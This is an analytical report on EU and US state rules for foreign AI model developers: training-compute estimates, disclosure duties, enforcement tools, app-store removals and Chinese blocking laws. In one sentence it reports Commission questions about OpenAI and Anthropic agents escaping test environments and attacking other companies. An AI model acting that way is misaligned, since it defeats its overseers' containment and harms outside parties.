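A developer rarely publishes its total training compute, but an outsider can often estimate most of it with this formula:

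**compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For every token, each active parameter takes part in roughly six operations, two when the model makes its prediction and four when training corrects it. Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 72 percent of the threshold for the EU presumption.

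The word "active" matters because GLM and DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses about 40 billion for any one token. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active, and lets providers count operations from the architecture in other cases. Putting all 744 billion parameters into the formula would give about 1.3 × 10^26 operations and wrongly place GLM-5 far above the threshold.

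The table uses the developers' published parameter and token counts. It includes Llama 3 405B, a dense model from the American company Meta, for comparison.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |
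| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | at least 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94% |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

The estimate for Llama matches one by Austria's telecoms regulator, RTR, which the German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites.

An investigator can sometimes check the result against hardware figures. The Commission's other method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for V3's pre-training, on Nvidia H800 chips with a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second. To perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, the chips would have needed to run at about 35 percent of their peak. That is plausible, so the two sets of published figures are consistent. If the result had been 90 percent, the investigator would have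 good reason to doubt the token count or the chip-hours.

These estimates mostly leave out computing done after pre-training. The Commission counts all computing that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. It also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The formula also ignores the extra computing needed to relate tokens to one another across a long text, though this is usually small in a large model.

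Computing used for safety tests, failed experiments or training a teacher model for distillation does not count towards the threshold. The last exclusion benefits developers that copy stronger models. A company that trains on private answers from an American model should count the computing that produced those answers, but not the much larger amount used to train the American model.

The presumption would apply to GLM-5 only if the uncounted compute added at least 46 percent to the estimate. That seems unlikely for the original release, but less so for its successors. If Zhipu built GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.4 on the same pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as one model with GLM-5 and add the later training to the total. A family of models could therefore pass the threshold months after the first one went on sale.

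Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek V4 Pro crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It needs only 6 percent more computing to reach it, and DeepSeek wrote that post-training for the earlier V3.2 used more than a tenth as much computing as pre-training. The same proportion would put V4 Pro at about 1.03 × 10^25. The Commission accepts a 30 percent margin of error in a provider's own estimate, so DeepSeek might honestly report a figure above or below the threshold. An assessor should record V4 Pro as near the threshold and ask DeepSeek for its full calculation.

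Providers must estimate compute before a large training run begins and notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider estimated it. The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, so an assessor should check that list before relying on a private estimate.

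### Designation below the threshold

The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

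The registered-user test works badly for open weights, because people don't need to register to use a downloaded copy. The Commission would probably have to rely on capability tests, and then decide what "equivalent" means for a model a few months behind the best closed ones. A developer could reasonably argue that a model three months behind does not match the most advanced models. The Commission could reply that the Act's criteria include impact as well as capability, and that anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

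The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. For an open-weight developer, they would include appointing a representative and preparing documentation that the law had not required of it before. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has detailed new reasons. A provider whose model passed the compute threshold can instead argue in its notification that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that the provider's safeguards have removed the risk.

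The threshold does not appear to have changed, though the Commission could change it by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission took up the question in 2025, after DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to produce a model that competed with far more expensive American ones. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and new systemic-risk criteria as an item to set aside. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in May.

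Critics of the threshold make two complaints. Training compute keeps growing, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* also argues that an efficient developer can build a dangerous model while staying below it. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second. The power to designate models individually was meant to cover efficiently built models, but the Commission has to find and assess those itself, whereas developers have to report models that cross the threshold.

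### When another company hosts or changes the model

A European business often gets a Chinese model from an American website or cloud service, which can make it unclear which company has the disclosure duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is still the provider, so Hugging Face does not become the provider of Zhipu's GLM-5 by hosting it. A Dutch firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on GLM-5 has duties for its chatbot, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, but it does not have to explain how Zhipu trained the model.

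An exception applies if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. Tencent, for example, has published some of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply there. If a company sells a product built on such a model in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, and it would have to publish a summary of training data it has never seen. A buyer should therefore read the licence before relying on the developer to meet the disclosure duties.

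A customer that modifies a model can also become a provider, though this is rare. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For GLM-5, a third is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a French company trains GLM-5 further on 10 billion tokens of legal documents. By the same formula, this takes 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about a thousandth of that threshold. The company would need about 9.5 trillion tokens to reach it.

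If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed limit applies instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which the French company would reach with about 140 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can leave its European customers with a limit almost 70 times lower than if it disclosed them. Customers therefore have a practical reason, apart from AI safety, to ask for those figures.

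A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is one too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties that apply to such models.

These rules can leave an open model without complete documentation. The original developer may be exempt from most of the documentation duties, the host has none, and a typical modifier falls well below the one-third limit. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided for political reasons. Anyone examining such a model would need to ask Perplexity about the changes and DeepSeek about the original model.

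### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover far fewer models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and nearly 15 times the estimated training compute of GLM-5. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

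New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that lawmakers also adopted California's revenue threshold, replacing an earlier test based on compute. Illinois's SB 315 targets much the same large developers but also requires annual independent audits from 2028.

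| Law | Who has duties | What they must publish or file |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All frontier developers | A transparency report with each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A yearly safety framework; results of risk assessments; confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Disclosure filings; published risk-management documents; incident reports |
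| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

Much of the Californian transparency report is basic information, such as the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports and any restrictions on its use (Mayer Brown, 2025). Large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a framework that explains how they identify and limit such risks. The framework covers the developer's internal use of its models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

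Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings. New York's deadline is 72 hours, and its Department of Financial Services will write detailed rules and enforce the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

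Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's SB 53 makes developers publish on their own websites, whereas comparable EU duties send information to regulators. This helps outside assessors, because a researcher or customer can read a Californian report without asking permission. Developers may redact parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Chinese secrecy law is not on that list, so a Beijing developer covered by SB 53 could not use it to justify leaving something out.

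Neither law exempts foreign companies. The Californian definition does not mention where a developer is based. The New York law covers models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, an insurance research and education company. It would probably cover a Chinese developer with a large enough model and New York customers. Coverage under the Californian law is a little less certain, because the state's courts generally presume that state laws do not govern conduct elsewhere. Offering a model to Californians looks like conduct in California, but the developer might argue that the state cannot regulate how its engineers use the model in Hangzhou.

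The compute threshold excludes most models in this field. According to the published figures, no GLM or DeepSeek model in the table comes near 10^26. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 556 billion active parameters to reach it, more than 11 times as many as V4 Pro. Alibaba may be the Chinese developer most likely to be covered, because it has ample revenue and keeps Qwen 4 closed. But outsiders can't calculate Qwen 4's compute without its parameter and token counts, so Alibaba has to do it.

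### How the revenue test treats Zhipu

Zhipu reported revenue of about RMB724 million for 2025, its latest full year. That is roughly $100 million, or a fifth of the threshold. Even if Zhipu trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would require only the transparency report and incident reports. Zhipu would not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments. The test for 2027 uses 2026 revenue, which would have to be about five times the 2025 figure to cross the threshold.

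The affiliates rule could change the result for other state-tied developers. Under SB 53, a developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its controlling owner. Humain's owner, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, also controls companies such as the telecoms group stc, whose revenue alone is many times the $500 million threshold. If Humain trained a frontier model, it would therefore be a large developer however little it earned itself. For DeepSeek, an assessor would add the revenue of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also controls. The revenue of Zhipu's state investors is not added, because none of them controls Zhipu.

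Revenue is a poor measure of Zhipu's resources, because its last funding round before the listing raised six times its 2025 revenue. A company can spend investors' money on a very capable model long before customers pay for it. Supporters of a revenue threshold usually argue that small companies cannot afford a compliance department and that the most capable models come from rich companies anyway. Total spending on research and computing would be a better test of whether a company is rich, although private companies do not always publish it.

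California may change these numbers. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers would have to adopt any update.

### What stock exchanges require

A listed developer has further duties that apply whatever its models can do. Zhipu, which is listed in Hong Kong, must announce its annual results within three months of the end of its financial year and its half-year results within two months of the end of the half-year. It must also publish an annual report with audited accounts, obtain approval for some large or related-party transactions, and promptly announce inside information, meaning facts likely to affect the share price significantly. By the end of March 2027, its results should show whether its revenue passed $500 million in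 2026.

Alibaba has similar duties in Hong Kong and also files an annual report with the US SEC. That report must describe the main risks to the business and how the company manages cybersecurity. If DeepSeek goes ahead with its Shanghai listing, Chinese rules will require regular accounts as well as a prospectus.

Very little of this concerns model safety. Under the inside-information rule, Zhipu would have to announce a government ban if losing the affected customers was likely to move its share price. If its engineers found that a new GLM model could help someone break into a power company's network, the rule would require disclosure only if that finding was also likely to move the share price. Investors and the public can have quite different interests here, since a model that is unusually good at hacking might be worth more to some customers.

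Hong Kong's rules on environmental, social and governance reporting come closest to the subject. Listed companies must report on "product responsibility", including their policies on product safety and customer privacy, or explain why they have left something out. Zhipu could use that part of the report to describe how it tests GLM for dangerous abilities, but a few paragraphs on data protection and customer complaints might satisfy the rule.

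The accounts are more useful for checking other claims. If Zhipu's spending on computing doubled in a year when it claimed to have trained only small models, an investigator should ask what the money paid for. The comparison would be rough, since computing costs can also include failed experiments and serving customers. Auditors check that the costs are real and recorded in the right place, not whether a model is safe or how many tokens it was trained on.

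## Enforcing a duty against a developer with no local presence

If Zhipu stopped publishing accounts, the Hong Kong exchange could suspend trading in its shares. The European Commission has no comparable leverage over a developer whose staff, servers and bank accounts are all in Beijing. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had formal powers under the AI Act to question such a developer, order corrections and impose fines. If these powers fail, authorities can use other laws against the companies that distribute the developer's products in Europe. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but it also affects European users.

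### The steps open to the Commission

Suppose a Beijing developer sells access to a general-purpose model in Europe and has published no summary of its training data. The AI Office would normally begin by inviting the developer to talk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the first choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Firms that build their own products on a model can also start the process by filing a complaint if they believe its provider has broken the rules, through the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

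If the developer does not reply, the Commission can take any or all of the steps below, in any order.

| Step | What the Commission does | If the developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request (Article 91) | Asks for documents or information by a deadline | It can impose a fine |
| Contact through the representative (Article 54) | Puts the same questions to the developer's representative in the EU | The representative must resign and explain why, if it believes the developer is breaking the Act |
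| Access to the model (Article 92) | Requires access so that it can evaluate the model | It can impose a fine, or test any published weights |
| Order to correct (Article 93) | Tells the developer to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk | It can impose a fine or restrict the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Sets an amount after hearing the developer | It can collect from assets in the EU |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Tells the developer to limit the model's availability or take it off the market | It needs help from companies that distribute the model |
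| Action through intermediaries (other laws) | Asks app stores, hosts or other firms in Europe to act | Those firms have assets in the EU and can be fined |

The Commission should first check that the duty already applies. Older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a request about DeepSeek's V4 has a firmer basis than one about R1.

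The European Commission's *Article 91* requires a formal request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for a false or misleading answer. The provider or its representative must answer. A lawyer can send the reply, but the developer remains responsible for its accuracy. An authority that may later fine a developer for not answering should keep proof of when and where it delivered the request, since a developer without a European office can plausibly say that the request never reached the right person.

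A representative makes delivery much easier. But Article 54 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the representative to resign over a breach, in which case the Commission loses its local contact just as it learns that something is wrong. A developer with an open-source exemption may have no representative.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, and for access to the computers that host it. It can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees, and can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer in Hangzhou could refuse all of this, which would leave the Commission with whatever weights the developer has published.

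Orders under the European Commission's *Article 93* range from publishing a missing document to recalling the model. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. If a developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. In an emergency, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including a block on placing the model on the market.

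All these orders are addressed to the provider. If the provider ignores an order to withdraw a model, the order does not by itself oblige Apple or Hugging Face to remove anything. Even a provider willing to comply with a recall could not retrieve weights that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose the fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, plus any time spent in court. If the infringement is continuing, the period starts only when it ends, so a developer gains little by waiting.

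### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers before the authorities, so he had reason to see the requests early. On 26 August, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman on requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The date of 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* must therefore be wrong.

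Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on security and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The security questions covered the use of outside experts to test models and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq reports that the questions on copyright and training data went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

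In an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) on 9 October, Virkkunen said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests. She did not name them or say which questions they got. The spokesman's "Asia" could include the Gulf, but the Commission has not publicly identified a recipient there. In Lisbon a month later, Virkkunen said that the companies had replied to the first requests and that the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She was speaking of the largest companies and did not say whether any Chinese ones were among them. Her statements therefore do not establish whether Zhipu or DeepSeek has answered Brussels or refused.

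Mätzler reports that the AI Office headed each request "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies have no obligation to answer a "simple" request for some AI systems, and a developer's lawyers might claim the same for models. The claim looks weak, because Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information and Article 101 lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. No court has ruled on this yet, and the Commission could avoid the dispute by using a different heading on future requests.

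The Commission has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic furthest. On 6 November it sent them further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported in early December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information.

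The AI Office can use a developer's answers to ask further questions, but it has very little to work with if the developer stays silent. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also wanted officials to verify what providers declare about their computing and test results. Such checks require staff, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety, covering every advanced model sold in Europe.

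### Calculating the fine and collecting it

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the most the Commission can impose is the higher of two amounts:

**maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover**

The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 million, 3 percent is €1.2 million, so the maximum is €15 million. Article 99, which sets fines for other breaches of the Act, limits small companies to the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101 has no such exception.

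| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| None (a research institute) | €0 | €15 million |
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million |
| About €90 million (Zhipu in 2025) | €2.7 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

The percentage only matters if turnover exceeds €500 million. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover and does not specify whether a parent's revenue counts. Including it could greatly increase the maximum fine for a company such as Humain, which is owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

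These are maximum amounts. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A small developer that fails to answer a letter for the first time would probably be fined much less than €15 million, which is more than a third of the €40 million company's annual turnover.

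The EU treaties make a Commission fine enforceable in every member state through the ordinary national procedures for recovering debts. A bailiff could freeze the developer's account at a Frankfurt bank, seize its servers in the EU or claim money that a Dutch customer owes it. If the developer has no assets in the EU, the Commission would need a court in the developer's home country to enforce the fine, and courts generally refuse to collect foreign fines. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to enforce a final decision but contains no procedure for collecting outside the EU.

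A €1.2 million fine would be just as uncollectable as a €15 million one. The representative would not have to pay in the developer's place, because Article 101 provides for fines on providers. A representative can receive the decision and pass it on, and may persuade the developer to pay.

Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking data protection law. The French regulator added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order.

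A fine can still influence a developer that wants to do business in Europe later, because the Commission can try to collect if the developer opens a Paris office or signs a large German customer within the five years. A large fine may give a developer with no such plans a reason to stop selling in Europe. If the developer with €40 million in turnover earns €2 million of it there, the maximum fine equals seven and a half years of its European sales.

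An office in the EU gives officials a place to inspect, but it does not guarantee that the company will answer their questions. In a case that did not concern AI, EU officials inspected the Dublin-based European headquarters of Temu, the Chinese-owned shopping platform, in December 2025. Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu failed to comply with several requests for information and documents. The Commission can at least pursue Temu's European assets.

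### DeepSeek and the data protection authorities

National authorities had already tried some of these methods on DeepSeek under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. But the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. On 30 January the Garante rejected the reply as insufficient and used its emergency powers to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

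DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. Italy blocked DeepSeek over a lack of information about how it used personal data, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*, which draws on Reuters. The order did not affect DeepSeek's weights, which Italians could still download from Hugging Face.

DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with an Italian regulator. In January 2026, the country's competition and consumer authority closed a separate case after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. DeepSeek may have been more willing because warnings are easy to add and did not require it to move data out of China or let anyone examine its servers.

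In May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet the GDPR's conditions for sending personal data outside the EU or withdraw its app voluntarily. DeepSeek did neither, and on 27 June Kamp asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores. She said that DeepSeek had not shown convincingly that German users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's, and that Chinese authorities had extensive rights of access to such data. Mediafax reports that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

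Kamp based her request to Apple and Google on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone, including an authority, notify a hosting service of illegal content, and the service must then examine the notice and decide what to do. A notice is not an order to remove the app, but a company that leaves illegal content online after learning of it can become liable. Kamp could therefore put pressure on Apple and Google, which have large European businesses, although she had very little leverage over DeepSeek.

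The objection to this route is that it leaves Apple and Google, which both sell AI services, to judge whether a competitor's app breaks European data protection law. They also have an incentive to remove the app whenever they are unsure, because keeping it exposes them to legal risk and removing it does them almost no harm. A developer can contest a removal, but only after it has lost access to new users. A formal order from a data protection authority, which the developer can challenge in court, gives it better protection.

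DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea in February 2025 on the advice of the data protection commission, and restored them at the end of April with a revised privacy policy. The loss of new users may have encouraged DeepSeek to cooperate, but it is hard to know how much, since it had already appointed a local representative and acknowledged paying too little attention to Korean law before the suspension began.

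App stores can remove or restore an app without any announcement from a regulator. To check whether the app is currently available in Italy or Germany, an assessor should look for it in that country's store and try the website separately. The assessor should report the legal order and the app's actual availability separately, with a date for each.

### Bans on government devices

A government can ban an app from its own devices without proving that the developer broke the law, because it is deciding what its staff may install. The Netherlands and Australia both banned DeepSeek's app from government devices without charging the company. Australia did so on 4 February 2025 through a security direction to its agencies.

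These bans keep official documents off DeepSeek's servers if staff obey them and do not use their own phones instead. They give DeepSeek little reason to disclose anything, because it earned almost nothing from Dutch or Australian officials using the app.

Mediafax reported in June 2025 that some American lawmakers planned a bill to stop executive agencies from using any AI model developed in China. The ban would cover even a downloaded model run on an agency's own disconnected computers, which send nothing to China. Supporters can reply that the model itself might write insecure code or give slanted answers. That concern is reasonable, but testing the model would settle it better than looking at where data go. A ban without a research exception would also stop government testers such as CAISI from examining the models.

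Officials may not know which model they are using. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators worry companies unwittingly rely on Chinese AI through open-source software. A ministry that buys software from those companies has the same problem. A public buyer can require each bidder to name the underlying model, say where it runs and report any change during the contract. This disclosure duty is useful because the bidder usually has a local office and wants to be paid.

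### Choosing where to intervene

An authority that cannot make the developer comply can ask which other companies stand between it and its users.

| Point of enforcement | What it can stop | What remains available | Cost to users and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | New installations and usually updates | Installed copies, the website, downloaded weights | Users may miss security fixes; researchers lose a way to study the app |
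| Cloud hosts | Access to the model on that cloud | The developer's own service, other clouds, downloaded weights | Businesses must switch models; researchers without their own chips lose access |
| Model repositories | New downloads from that website | Existing copies, mirrors and modified versions | Researchers lose the documented original |
| Payment services | Subscriptions and paid use of the developer's service | Free services, downloaded weights, access through resellers | Small firms may lose prepaid credit |
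| Public buyers | Use by the agencies concerned | All private use | Agencies may pay more; public researchers need an exception |

App stores are the easiest to reach, and the Commission has already questioned them about other kinds of AI. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent came into force. The same day, the Commission sent DSA requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they prevented the spread of apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It could ask similar questions about a developer's chatbot if it believed the chatbot was illegal. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office supervises most chatbots that run on their own developer's model, so one office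 can usually examine both the chatbot and the model. National authorities remain responsible for data protection.

Action against cloud hosts can increase the data transfers a regulator wants to prevent. When Microsoft or Amazon runs DeepSeek's open weights in a European data centre, customers' questions don't have to go to China. If a regulator made those companies drop the model, some customers would switch to DeepSeek's own cheaper service, which would send their questions to servers in China. Restricting cloud hosts makes more sense if the model itself is dangerous, for example because it gives strong help with hacking. Even then, a criminal group with enough computers could run the model without a cloud company.

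Removing open weights from a repository would do more before they are widely distributed, but an authority would rarely know about an infringement that early. If Hugging Face removed GLM-5, people could still get it from ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China, or from anyone who had kept a copy. The MIT licence allows users to republish the weights, and modified versions may have names that do not mention GLM, so an authority would have to find and report each copy or modified version.

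Taking down the original would also hinder people who check models. A repository page normally shows the files, their history and the developer's description of the model, so two laboratories can confirm they tested the same version. Someone who downloads GLM-5 from a stranger's mirror has to compare its digital fingerprint with a trusted record to be sure nobody has altered it. If a regulator orders a removal, it should ask the repository to preserve those records and keep a copy available to accredited testers.

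Cutting off payment services would affect the developer's income most directly, but a fine alone does not oblige a bank to refuse the developer's transactions. Asset-freezing sanctions do, but they need a separate political decision. The effect would also depend on how the developer is funded. A company that relies on subscriptions to a closed model could lose its European business within weeks, while a state-funded institute that gives its weights away might be barely affected.

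If a developer has not published a required document, such as a training summary, the most proportionate measure is probably for public bodies and large business customers to refuse to buy from it until it does. Other users keep access in the meantime. An unlawful data transfer justifies action against the app, because the app sends the data. European authorities cannot remove weights from circulation once they are public, so if those weights have a dangerous ability, the authorities would do better to warn the likely victims and help them strengthen their defences.

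## Getting inspectors onto the developer's premises

A regulator can press Apple to drop an app without entering the developer's offices. But someone independent has to examine the developer's records to learn what data went into a model or to see the results of the developer's own safety tests, and those records are usually in Beijing, Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi. The developer has to agree, because it controls the building and the passwords. Its government usually has to agree too, because foreign officials may not inspect anything on its territory without permission.

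A private auditor may need less permission. If Zhipu hired an accounting firm to check its training records for its own use, the firm would need a contract and perhaps visas. But if the firm planned to pass its findings to the European Commission or the US Commerce Department, Chinese authorities might regard it as gathering evidence for a foreign state. Its local staff would bear much of the risk. In March 2023 Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined Mintz about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval.

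### Chinese laws on handing over records

A blocking statute is a home-state law that forbids or restricts giving information to foreign authorities or complying with foreign measures. China has several such laws, and an AI audit could involve any of those in the table.

| Law | What it restricts | Who can give permission |
|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law (2021), Article 36 | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | The competent Chinese authorities |
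| Personal Information Protection Law (2021), Article 41 | The same, for personal information | The competent Chinese authorities |
| Securities Law (revised 2019), Article 177 | Investigations in China by foreign securities regulators; sending documents on securities business abroad | The securities regulator, with other departments |
| State Secrets Law (revised 2024) | Disclosing state secrets | The responsible state departments |
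| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021), Article 12 | Carrying out, or helping with, foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations | Separate commerce ministry rules allow some requests for exemption |

The Data Security Law matters most for training records. The EU's AI Office probably counts as a law enforcement body under Article 36, since it can investigate and the Commission can fine. Britain's AISI cannot punish anyone, so Article 36 less clearly covers a voluntary visit by its testers. The American testing centre, CAISI, cannot punish anyone either, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which put Zhipu on the Entity List. A Chinese lawyer would therefore have good reason to ask for approval before letting CAISI in.

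For serious breaches, the Chinese law allows authorities to fine a company up to RMB5 million (roughly €600,000) and revoke its business licence. The EU's maximum fine for ignoring a request is at least €15 million. The Chinese penalty would still be the greater threat to a developer with no European assets, because China can collect the fine and close the company.

The State Secrets Law is harder to plan around because the developer may not know which documents it covers. The 2024 revision added a duty to protect "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked from a public body. A file about a chatbot that Zhipu built for a ministry might qualify. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which works closely with government, presumably has more such files than a consumer app company.

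Under the sanctions law, an audit's purpose matters. If an auditor collects evidence to help Washington decide whether to restrict a developer, Beijing could treat the work as assisting a discriminatory foreign measure. An audit that a customer requests before signing a contract is much easier to defend, even if the auditor asks many of the same questions.

New Chinese rules may have raised these risks in 2026. On 30 November the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned companies that, under some Chinese regulations, China could seize their assets if they complied with American sanctions or export controls. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the warning also applied to companies that check their supply chains, and that it included possible limits on managers and staff entering or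 leaving China. Asking where a developer bought its chips is a supply chain check, so AI auditors could face the same risks, and audit firms will be reluctant to send staff who might not be able to leave.

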